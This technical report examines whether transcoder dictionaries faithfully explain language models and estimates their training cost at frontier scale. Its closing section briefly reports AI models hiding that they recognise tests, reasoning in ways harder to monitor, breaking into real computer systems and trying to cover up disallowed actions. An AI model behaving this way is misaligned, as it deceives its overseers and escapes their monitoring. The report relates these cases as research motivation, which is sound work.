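The simplest faithful dictionary has one feature for each of the model's five neurons. The sparsest shortcut is a lookup table, with one first-layer feature for each of the 12 inputs on which any neuron fires. For example, $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 on (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other 15 inputs, so it can write $e$, $g$ and $i$ all at once. The numbers of active features compare as follows, assuming an output bias so that silent neurons cost nothing:

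| Input | Number of such inputs | Copy of the neurons | Lookup table | Trained CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ, e.g. (1, −1, 1, −1) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| One pair differs, e.g. (1, −1, 1, 1) | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Neither pair differs, e.g. (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 0.75 | about 2 |

PLTs could also use a lookup table in the first layer, but they would still need a second-layer feature on the four yes inputs, for an average of 1.0. Cross-layer transcoders don't need that feature because their first-layer features can write directly to the second layer's output.

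The trained CLT was less sparse than the lookup table, and even than a copy of the neurons. Its second layer became inactive only when the sparsity penalty was high enough, so the penalty clearly matters. But the shortcut the CLT learned was less sparse than a faithful solution, so the number of active features can't fully explain why it learned that shortcut.

In larger models, the incentive arises mainly because the penalty joins all of a feature's decoder vectors into one and uses the length of that vector. Sixteen vectors of length 1 have a joint length of 4, so one feature that writes to 16 layers gets a much smaller penalty than 16 separate features. The tanh in the penalty strengthens this effect. With $c = 4$, the value Shabalin and Piotrowski used for some of their transcoders, a feature with an activation of 1 and one decoder vector of length 1 has a penalty of 0.999. Writing to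 a second layer adds less than 0.001, while a separate feature in that layer would add another 0.999.

Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths of each layer's decoder vector, though they had not yet tested this. If the sum stays inside the tanh, the penalty for strongly active features would still be about 1, however many layers they write to. They also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

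The lookup table matches the model only on the inputs used for training. On (1.5, −1.5, 1, 1), the model's $e$ is 2, so $i$ is 1, while the lookup table gives 0. They also respond differently to interventions. If a researcher blocks $e$ on the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the model's $i$ falls to 0, but the lookup table's $i$ stays at 1 because it does not depend on $e$.

### Signs of the same problem in language models

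The evidence from language models is indirect because nobody knows their true circuits. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on GPT-2 small with similar settings. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had about the same number in every layer. On several dozen prompts for Gemma 2 2B, almost all of an open CLT's contributions to the output came from features in the first two layers. With Gemma Scope's PLTs, the contributions built up steadily with depth.

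Some of this is expected, since a CLT is meant to represent a repeated concept only once, at an early layer. The two Gemma dictionaries also came from different training runs, so their design may not explain all of the difference.

A case study on the MIT software licence gives stronger evidence. Gemma 2 2B completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the PLT graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs in general. The verb features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers could not find a counterpart to these features in the CLT, whose graph led mostly to early features for particular tokens.

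The PLT graph therefore suggests that Gemma combines general grammar with some memorised text, while the CLT graph suggests pure memorisation. The successful interventions on new text favour the PLT account. But the comparison covers only one prompt, and Lange and colleagues accept that the extra steps could come from the PLTs rather than from Gemma.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the less a feature resembled any neuron in the layer where it reads, the larger the share of its output that went to later layers, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers are unfaithful. However, a feature that several layers compute together would also resemble no single neuron and write to many layers, so a faithful CLT could show the same correlation.

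### Single-layer transcoders can memorise too

Using PLTs doesn't remove the problem. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a single-layer transcoder to take the absolute value of each entry in a vector. It learned the right features, $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$ for each entry. Olah then changed the training data so that about 5% of it was copies of one vector, with 1 in the first three entries and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature for that vector alone, and the features for the first three entries shifted so that they no longer fired on it.

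The transcoder used one active feature for that vector instead of three, although the function it was copying treats the vector like any other. The amount of memorisation depended on the product of the vector's frequency and the strength of the sparsity pressure. Olah presents this as a very preliminary result, but it does show that a transcoder can memorise something that the underlying model has not.

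### Perturbation tests on the 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness in a real 18-layer model by perturbing it and its local replacement model in the same way. The local replacement model matches the original exactly before any perturbation. They altered an earlier feature at a single token position, or added a random vector or a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream there. With attention patterns frozen in both models, they compared how the two models' activations changed at each later layer.

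One layer after the disturbance, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so at this distance the replacement model seems to get the size of the response about right and its direction partly wrong.

The match got worse with each additional layer. The direction drifted gradually, but the size could be very wrong. The team suspects this is because the local replacement model lacks the underlying model's normalisation, which rescales a vector when it grows.

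Widening the dictionary did not improve faithfulness, although it improved both reconstruction error and the graph scores on the same model. Accuracy in direction was similar across dictionary sizes, with signs that the largest dictionaries were slightly less faithful, and errors in magnitude were worse in larger dictionaries. Because the loss in directional accuracy is small, these tests are better evidence that width fails to improve faithfulness than that it seriously harms it.

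PLTs had broadly similar results. Their squared error was lower one layer after the disturbance, but errors then built up slightly faster in the largest PLTs. Shortcuts across layers therefore can't explain most of the mismatch. One guess is that memorisation of the kind Olah describes could be part of the reason, since a wider dictionary has room for more features that each fit only a few inputs.

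### Narrower features

Features become more specific as dictionaries widen. None of the "during" features that Ameisen and colleagues found for Haiku was active on all twelve prompts. General features can also stop firing on cases that more specific features cover. For example, a feature for US cities may stop firing on New York and Los Angeles once those cities have their own features.

Olah treats this kind of splitting as a problem of simplicity, not faithfulness, because many narrow features can still describe a computation correctly. In practice, if twelve prompts activate twelve different features, it is hard to tell whether Haiku has a separate rule for each context or one general rule that the dictionary has divided up. A narrower dictionary would have more general features, but it would also reconstruct less accurately.

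### The case for trusting the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues also have evidence that their graphs are a good guide to the underlying model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph one at a time and measured how much each later feature changed. The size of the change had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph, so the graphs ranked the effects fairly well. A feature's influence along all paths also predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge or activation did.

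Part of the 0.72 correlation is expected, because with attention frozen, fixed weights determine the direct effect of one feature on another, and an intervention is almost bound to confirm it. If feature A activates B and B activates C, a better test is whether suppressing A also weakens C. The correlation also reflects only the order of the effects, not their size.

The case studies test these longer chains. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path handles the last digits and others the approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. But the interventions are coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, chose the layers where the effect was largest, and often had to push features to negative values to change the output.

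Anthropic's researchers use the graphs only to form hypotheses, which they then test by intervening in the underlying model. These tests catch many false claims, but they can also confirm a circuit that is missing a step. Suppose a researcher suppresses the toy CLT's feature for (1, −1, 1, −1). This removes $e$ and $g$ from the first layer's output, so the model's real second layer no longer fires and the answer disappears, as one would expect from the one-step graph. To expose the missing step, the researcher would have to block $e$ and $g$ from the second layer's input while leaving everything else unchanged. Lange and colleagues recommend this kind of test, but a researcher needs some idea of where a step might be missing to run it.

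### A second measurement

The simplest addition to an error-share target would be to check how well the replacement model predicts the next token. This catches some failures that reconstruction error misses. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes transcoders trained with an extra "bridging" loss that helps their outputs work with the model's later layers. Without this loss, reconstruction error stayed very low, but the model's predictions moved further from the original's, especially when transcoders replaced the final layers. The toy CLT would still pass this check, because it has the right output on every input it was trained on.

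A second option is to compare Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobian of layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and that of a transcoder for the layer. The transcoder features that closely match single neurons reached the same score on their own, while the rest reached about 0.05. A few dozen active features can't capture the whole Jacobian, so perfect agreement isn't possible, but the layer's most active neurons did as well as the transcoder or better.

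Jacobians can also guide training. In Olah's toy model, penalising the difference between the two Jacobians removed the memorised feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder whose features had to resemble small combinations of neurons, and it matched the Jacobian better than the standard version did, even though its reconstruction error was 0.018 higher.

The comparison would show that the toy CLT uses a different mechanism from the model. On (1, −1, 1, −1), a small increase in $e$ raises the model's $i$ by the same amount but has no effect in the CLT. But a low score is hard to interpret for CLTs in general, because by design they do some of the work of later layers with features that read from earlier ones. The method also covers only small changes at one layer, while an attribution graph is meant to explain chains of several steps.

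The perturbation test is therefore the better measure to use alongside an error-share target. Researchers should report the cosine similarity between the original and replacement models' responses to a change in an earlier feature, along with the error in the size of the response. They should measure both over at least as many layers as the graph's main paths cross, and at every dictionary width they compare. If a wider dictionary raises the replacement score from 0.6 to 0.9 without changing either measurement, more of the graph is labeled, but its predictions about interventions are no more reliable.

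## The width and cost of a dictionary for a frontier-scale model

Training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features, the width Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, would take about 8% of the compute that Meta spent on pretraining its 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Ten times as many features would take about 3.5 times the pretraining compute. If OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 applies, the extra features would lower reconstruction error by only five or six percentage points. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) would take about a thirtieth as much compute as CLTs at either width. These figures come from a simple formula and several assumptions, some of which could be badly wrong.

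### The cost formula

Suppose a dictionary has $n$ features over all layers and trains on $t$ tokens from a model with $L$ layers and a residual stream of $d$ entries. Each feature has one encoder vector and, in a CLT, an average of roughly $L/2$ decoder vectors, all with $d$ entries. The dictionary therefore has about $nd(1 + L/2)$ parameters.

For each token, training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per parameter. The forward pass needs one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as much work. This gives

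$$C_{CLT} \approx 6\,t\,n\,d\left(1 + \frac{L}{2}\right), \qquad C_{PLT} \approx 6\,t\,n\,d \times 2$$

The bracket becomes 2 for PLTs because each feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector.

Ameisen and colleagues published rough cost estimates for CLTs on two Gemma 2 models, and the formula comes within 3% of both:

| Model | Features, all layers | Tokens | Layers | $d$ | Formula (FLOPs) | Anthropic's estimate (FLOPs) |
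|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 26 | 2,304 | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 42 | 3,584 | 7.1 × 10²¹ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |

Anthropic probably calculated its figures with much the same arithmetic, so the match doesn't show that a real run would go as planned. It converted them to 210 and 3,844 hours on one H100 GPU by assuming the chip runs at half its peak speed.

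The formula predicts that the CLT Draye and colleagues trained on Llama 3.2 1B would take 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or about 19 H100-hours at half of peak speed. The run actually took 17 hours on eight GPUs, or 136 H100-hours, which is seven times the prediction. A large laboratory with well-tuned code would probably need fewer GPU-hours, but any estimate in GPU-hours could easily be several times too low.

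### Llama 3.1 405B as a stand-in

Developers don't publish the dimensions of today's strongest models. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is well behind those models but big enough to give a sense of scale. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 126 layers and a residual stream with 16,384 entries, and pretraining took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

For the dictionary, take the settings of Anthropic's largest run on Haiku, 30 million features and 16 billion tokens. The CLT would have about 31 trillion parameters, 78 times as many as the model it explains. Training it would take

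$$6 \times (1.6 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{7}) \times 16{,}384 \times 64 \approx 3.0 \times 10^{24}$$

Training the dictionary takes 8% as much compute as pretraining, or 1.7 million H100-hours at half of peak speed. At an illustrative price of two dollars per H100-hour, this costs about 3.4 million dollars.

The number of training tokens has to rise with width. The table below uses the exponent of 0.65 that OpenAI measured on GPT-4, so ten times the features need about 4.5 times the tokens and 45 times the compute. The errors come from OpenAI's formula, applied to the number of features in each layer:

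| Features, all layers | Features per layer | CLT cost (share of pretraining) | PLT cost (share of pretraining) | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 238,000 | 8% | 0.25% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 300 million | 2.4 million | 350% | 11% | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 3 billion | 24 million | 16,000% | 500% | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The compute estimate depends heavily on the token exponent. Anthropic increased training steps almost in proportion to the number of features. If tokens grow exactly in proportion, training the 300-million-feature CLT takes 7.9 times as much compute as pretraining, instead of 3.5 times. The lower figure also assumes that only average error matters, but a dictionary meant to learn rare concepts may need the longer training.

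The narrowest dictionary in the table, with 238,000 features, has about 4.5 features for each of the 53,248 neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 405B. That is just above the minimum of four that Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend.

On a 126-layer model, training a CLT takes 32 times as much compute as training PLTs with the same number of features and tokens. On the 18-layer model where Anthropic compared them, it took nearly five times as much. If training tokens grow with the number of features at the GPT-4 rate, the compute for one CLT could instead train PLTs with about eight times as many features, up from 2.6 times on the 18-layer model. Anthropic found CLTs at least as good as PLTs for equal compute, but this may not hold on a 126-layer model.

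### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models now use a mixture of experts, unlike Llama 3.1 405B. One example is A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active on any token. It has 61 layers and a residual stream of 7,168 entries (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

We can estimate its pretraining compute by assuming six FLOPs per active parameter per token and 17 trillion training tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives that token count for another mixture-of-experts model, which has 400 billion parameters. Pretraining would then have taken about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, less than a tenth of Llama's. A CLT with 30 million features would take 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 19% of the pretraining compute.

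The share is higher than for Llama because the mixture of experts reduces the compute needed for pretraining but not for the dictionary. A standard transcoder still compares every token with every feature.

Thirty million features would also be far too few. Each of A.X K2's 60 mixture-of-experts layers has 256 routed experts and one that is always active. At 2,048 neurons per expert, that is about 526,000 neurons per layer and nearly 32 million in the whole model, so the dictionary would have fewer features than the model has neurons. Four features per neuron would mean about 126 million features. By the same rules as before, training a CLT of that width would take about twice as much compute as pretraining, and training PLTs would take about 13% of pretraining compute.

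*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a larger open model of this type from July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers and 896 experts, of which it activates 16 per token. At that depth, a CLT has about 24 times as many parameters as PLTs with the same number of features.

### What ten times the width buys

Under the GPT-4 fit, making the dictionary ten times wider cuts the reducible part of the error by 31% with 32 active features and by 44% with 256, but leaves the constant part unchanged. Total error therefore falls from 0.40 to 0.34 with 32 active features and from 0.28 to 0.23 with 256, for a CLT that costs several times as much as the model.

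OpenAI fitted the formula to the residual stream at one layer of GPT-4, so applying it to MLP outputs at every layer of another model assumes that it holds there too. MLP outputs could be easier or harder to reconstruct, and a CLT can also draw on features from earlier layers. The sparsity settings are also permissive, since 32 active features in each of 126 layers would give a token about 4,000, compared with 235 in Anthropic's Haiku dictionary.

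A researcher reading an attribution graph cares about how much of it ends in error nodes. Two rough rules from the 18-layer model let us estimate this from reconstruction error. An error node's weight grows with the length of the error vector (the square root of the reconstruction error), and losses multiply along a path of about 2.3 steps. If the 30-million-feature CLT loses 20% per step, as in the "telephone" graph, its replacement score is about 0.60. Making the dictionary ten times wider raises the score to about 0.62, which is a very poor return for about $150 million at the illustrative price.

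The constant is the shakiest part of the fit, so it is worth repeating the sum without it. Suppose error falls steadily towards zero at the exponent for 256 active features, 0.25. Ten times the width then brings the replacement score to 0.67. Higher targets look like this:

| Target replacement score | Acceptable loss per step | Reduction in error | Features, all layers | CLT cost, compared with pretraining |
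|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14% | 2.2-fold | 730 million | 15 times |
| 0.80 | 9.2% | 6-fold | 40 billion | 11,000 times |
| 0.90 | 4.5% | 28-fold | 20 trillion | 300 million times |

This estimate is optimistic because fits without a constant usually give exponents smaller than 0.25, and because the starting point is a graph from a much smaller model, which was probably easier to reconstruct.

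PLTs have the same problem. Their paths are longer, so a score of 0.80 requires a loss of at most 5.9% per step. The loss in the PLT version of the telephone graph is 22%, and by the same arithmetic, reducing it to 5.9% would take about a million times the compute used for pretraining.

The conversion from reconstruction error to graph scores rests on very few measured points, and they disagree. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 from CLTs that leave 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained. If that relationship held for Llama 3.1 405B, a dictionary with 30 million features and 256 active per layer might score about 0.8, using 8% of pretraining compute. Based on the telephone graph, the same score would take thousands of times pretraining compute, or be out of reach if there is a floor, and a more careful compute formula would not resolve this disagreement.

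### Ways to cut the compute

Most of a CLT's compute goes to its decoder vectors, and nearly all of that work multiplies them by zero. Ameisen and colleagues note that the decoder's forward and backward passes and the encoder's backward pass need only the active features. They estimate that sparse kernels (GPU code that skips the inactive features) could reduce a CLT's FLOPs by a factor of up to $L/2$. For Llama 3.1 405B this factor is at most 63, which would bring the 30-million-feature CLT down to 0.13% of pretraining compute and the 300-million-feature one to about 6%.

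Anthropic's researchers had not built this. One obstacle is that the JumpReLU training method also sends a learning signal to inactive features, and sparse kernels would drop that signal. The researchers thought losing it might not matter, or that another activation function could avoid the problem.

CLT-Forge includes a sparse decoder, but its measurements show smaller real savings than the FLOP count suggests. GPUs are much slower at fetching scattered vectors from memory than at large dense multiplications. With a residual stream of 2,048 entries, the sparse method was faster only below about 20 active features for a dictionary 8 times as wide as the stream, 50 for one 16 times as wide, and 100 for one 32 times as wide. At these break-even points, the sparse method took as long to handle one active feature as dense multiplication took to handle 650 to 800 features. The sparse method's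 advantage should grow with dictionary width, because the dense method gets slower while the number of active features can stay the same.

The library switches to the sparse method during training, once few enough features are active. Llama 3.2 1B's dictionary had dropped below 100 active features by a third of the way through the run. If the first third of a run has to use dense multiplication, the whole run needs at least a third of the compute of a fully dense run, however fast the rest is. A TopK dictionary avoids this limit because it is sparse from the first step, and a wider dictionary could switch earlier.

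Another of Anthropic's ideas is to give each feature one decoder vector instead of a separate one for every later layer. All features would share one linear map for each pair of layers, which would convert the vector for the later layer. On Llama 3.1 405B, these maps would have 2.1 trillion parameters in total, regardless of dictionary width. The team had not tested whether this design preserves the benefits of a CLT.

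Lange and colleagues propose letting each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also save a lot of compute. If features write to their own layer and the next four, the bracketed term in the compute formula falls from 64 to 6.

| Design, for Llama 3.1 405B | Parameters, 30 million features | Cost, 30 million features | Cost, 300 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLT | 31 trillion | 8% | 350% |
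| CLT writing to five layers | 2.9 trillion | 0.7% | 33% |
| CLT with shared maps | 3.1 trillion | 0.8% | 13% |
| CLT with ideal sparse kernels | 31 trillion | 0.13% | 6% |
| PLTs | 1 trillion | 0.25% | 11% |

Training compute is given as a share of pretraining compute. With any of these savings, a large laboratory could train a 300-million-feature dictionary. The dictionary would still have the errors in the earlier table, because the savings reduce the compute needed for a given width without improving reconstruction at that width. Even with a 63-fold saving, the 40-billion-feature CLT would take about 180 times as much compute as pretraining.

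Restricting the subject matter is different because it can also lower the error, as it did for O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAEs. A dictionary with a tenth of the features, trained on a tenth of the tokens, takes a hundredth of the compute to train, so a laboratory could train separate dictionaries for, say, biology and computer security. Each one would be unreliable outside its subject, which is a serious weakness when researchers are looking for behaviour nobody expected.

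### Memory, networks and storage

A CLT with 31 trillion parameters is hard to fit on GPUs, even with enough compute to train it. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. That is about 500 terabytes, or the full memory of some 6,300 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The 300-million-feature version would need 63,000. PLTs with 30 million features would fit on about 200. Sparse kernels don't reduce the memory needed, because every decoder vector has to be stored even if it is rarely used. Shared maps and shorter reach each cut the memory about tenfold.

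Network traffic is the other constraint. Anthropic splits the features across GPUs, so each GPU computes only part of the prediction, and the GPUs have to add their parts together for every batch. A CLT's predictions cover every layer at once, so for the same amount of computation, each GPU sends $L$ times as much data as it would for PLTs, or 126 times as much on the Llama model. Sparse kernels would make network traffic more likely to be the bottleneck, since the GPUs would finish their arithmetic sooner.

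Ameisen and colleagues describe a way around this but had not implemented it. Each GPU would hold the decoder weights for a slice of the output instead of for a set of features. The GPUs would then need to exchange only the values of the few active features.

Storing the activations used for training also takes a lot of space. Draye and colleagues needed about 20 terabytes for 300 million tokens of Llama 3.2 1B's activations, or around 4 terabytes after compression. Scaling their figures by tokens, layers and the size of the residual stream gives about 67 petabytes for 16 billion tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, or 13 petabytes after compression. A company like Google could store this much, as it stored about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2.

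Computing the activations during training avoids storing them all beforehand. Running Llama 3.1 405B on 16 billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, which is less than 0.5% of the compute needed to train the standard CLT but about 14% of the compute needed to train PLTs. However, Anthropic found that dictionaries train significantly worse when the tokens aren't shuffled, so some storage is still needed to mix tokens from different documents. Anthropic suspects that a partial shuffle would be enough.

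### Labelling the features

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered features without descriptions. Researchers normally have a language model write the descriptions, using the passages on which each feature is most active. For example, CLT-Forge searches about 10 million tokens of text for these passages. A feature that fires once in 100 million tokens would usually have no passage in such a sample. Finding 20 examples would take about 2 billion tokens, but the search would use only around 0.01% of Llama's pretraining compute.

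Writing the descriptions takes more compute. If each feature takes 2,500 tokens and the labelling model has 405 billion parameters, describing 30 million features would take 75 billion tokens and about 6 × 10²² FLOPs. That adds 2% to the compute for a standard CLT but about 65% to the compute for PLTs. A smaller labelling model would reduce the labelling compute in proportion to its size, and a researcher could also label each feature only when it first appears in a graph.

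Checking the descriptions adds further expense, which researchers usually limit by sampling. One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's evaluations used between 50,000 and 80,000 calls to Claude as a judge. Making one call for each of 30 million features would take about 400 to 600 times as many. All their evaluations together took around 230 hours on H200 GPUs, compared with 665 to 790 hours for training the transcoders. Even in this small project, testing the dictionaries added roughly a third to the training compute.

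None of this includes people's time. In 2025, a researcher needed a few hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words. This may take longer with a wider dictionary, which leaves more nodes to group by hand. AI agents may well take over much of this analysis.

### What laboratories have chosen

The two companies that did the most to scale up dictionaries have both moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAE research in early 2025, after SAEs gave disappointing results on practical tasks. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the company's interpretability team, which includes Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and Lewis Smith, had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. The team also wanted to measure its progress with experiments.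 Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. The study examined whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test, a question that can be answered without a complete explanation of the model.

Google released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month, so it had not stopped building dictionaries. They had become one tool among several.

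Anthropic described a similar change on 3 December 2026, when Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year, away from breaking models down into components and towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and Anthropic's researchers now spend much of their time investigating why they did so.

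These reasons are more about urgency than cost, and the sums excerpted above don't show how much the cost of wide dictionaries influenced the decision. But a method that needs a new multi-trillion-parameter dictionary for each model is poorly suited to an investigation that has to finish in weeks.

One of Anthropic's newer tools has no dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used reinforcement learning to reward the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

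Such a description can mention any concept that has a name, however rare, so the method has no equivalent of dictionary width. The method still has reconstruction error, and nothing in training directly rewards descriptions for being true. Each description also covers what an activation contains at one point in the model, while an attribution graph is meant to show how the model computed those contents.

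Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues for using the model's own neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the evidence for superposition that led them to build dictionaries.

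Neurons need no training run and, if all of them are kept, leave no error nodes, but they make the graph much larger. A.X K2 uses 18,432 neurons per layer on each token. If the strongest 7.8% were enough there too, a graph would still have about 88,000 neurons per token before pruning, compared with a few hundred features in a CLT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the result carries over to the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret, but expects that at least some of it will. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

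### Whether to spend more

The best argument for using more compute is that the first dictionary takes little relative to what it might reveal. Training PLTs with 30 million features takes a quarter of a percent of the compute used to pretrain Llama, and a CLT with good sparse kernels might take less. Ameisen and colleagues stress that this compute is spent up front, and researchers can then reuse the dictionary for every prompt they trace. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model makes the choices it does. If models increasingly reason without writing it down, tools that show the steps of a computation become more valuable, and neither probes nor written descriptions of single activations show those steps.

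The pessimistic estimates may be wrong. The floor in the GPT-4 fit may come from the training method, and the open CLTs' scores suggest that graphs can be fairly complete at error levels people already reach.

A laboratory would have to train a new dictionary for each new model, and probably update it after heavy fine-tuning. In the available measurements, extra width lowers error slowly and does not make the replacement model respond to changes more like the original. Extra width also does not help explain attention patterns. The same money could pay for probes, audits with natural language autoencoders, or research into dictionaries with lower error at the same width.

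On these figures, a baseline dictionary looks like a reasonable use of compute for a company training frontier models, but a CLT ten times as wide does not. The company could test that judgement first by training a transcoder with 2.4 million features for a single layer of Llama 3.1 405B, which would take about 3.3 × 10²² FLOPs, under 0.1% of pretraining compute. Comparing it with narrower transcoders trained at the same L0 would show whether transcoder error on a large model is still falling at that width or has begun to level off.
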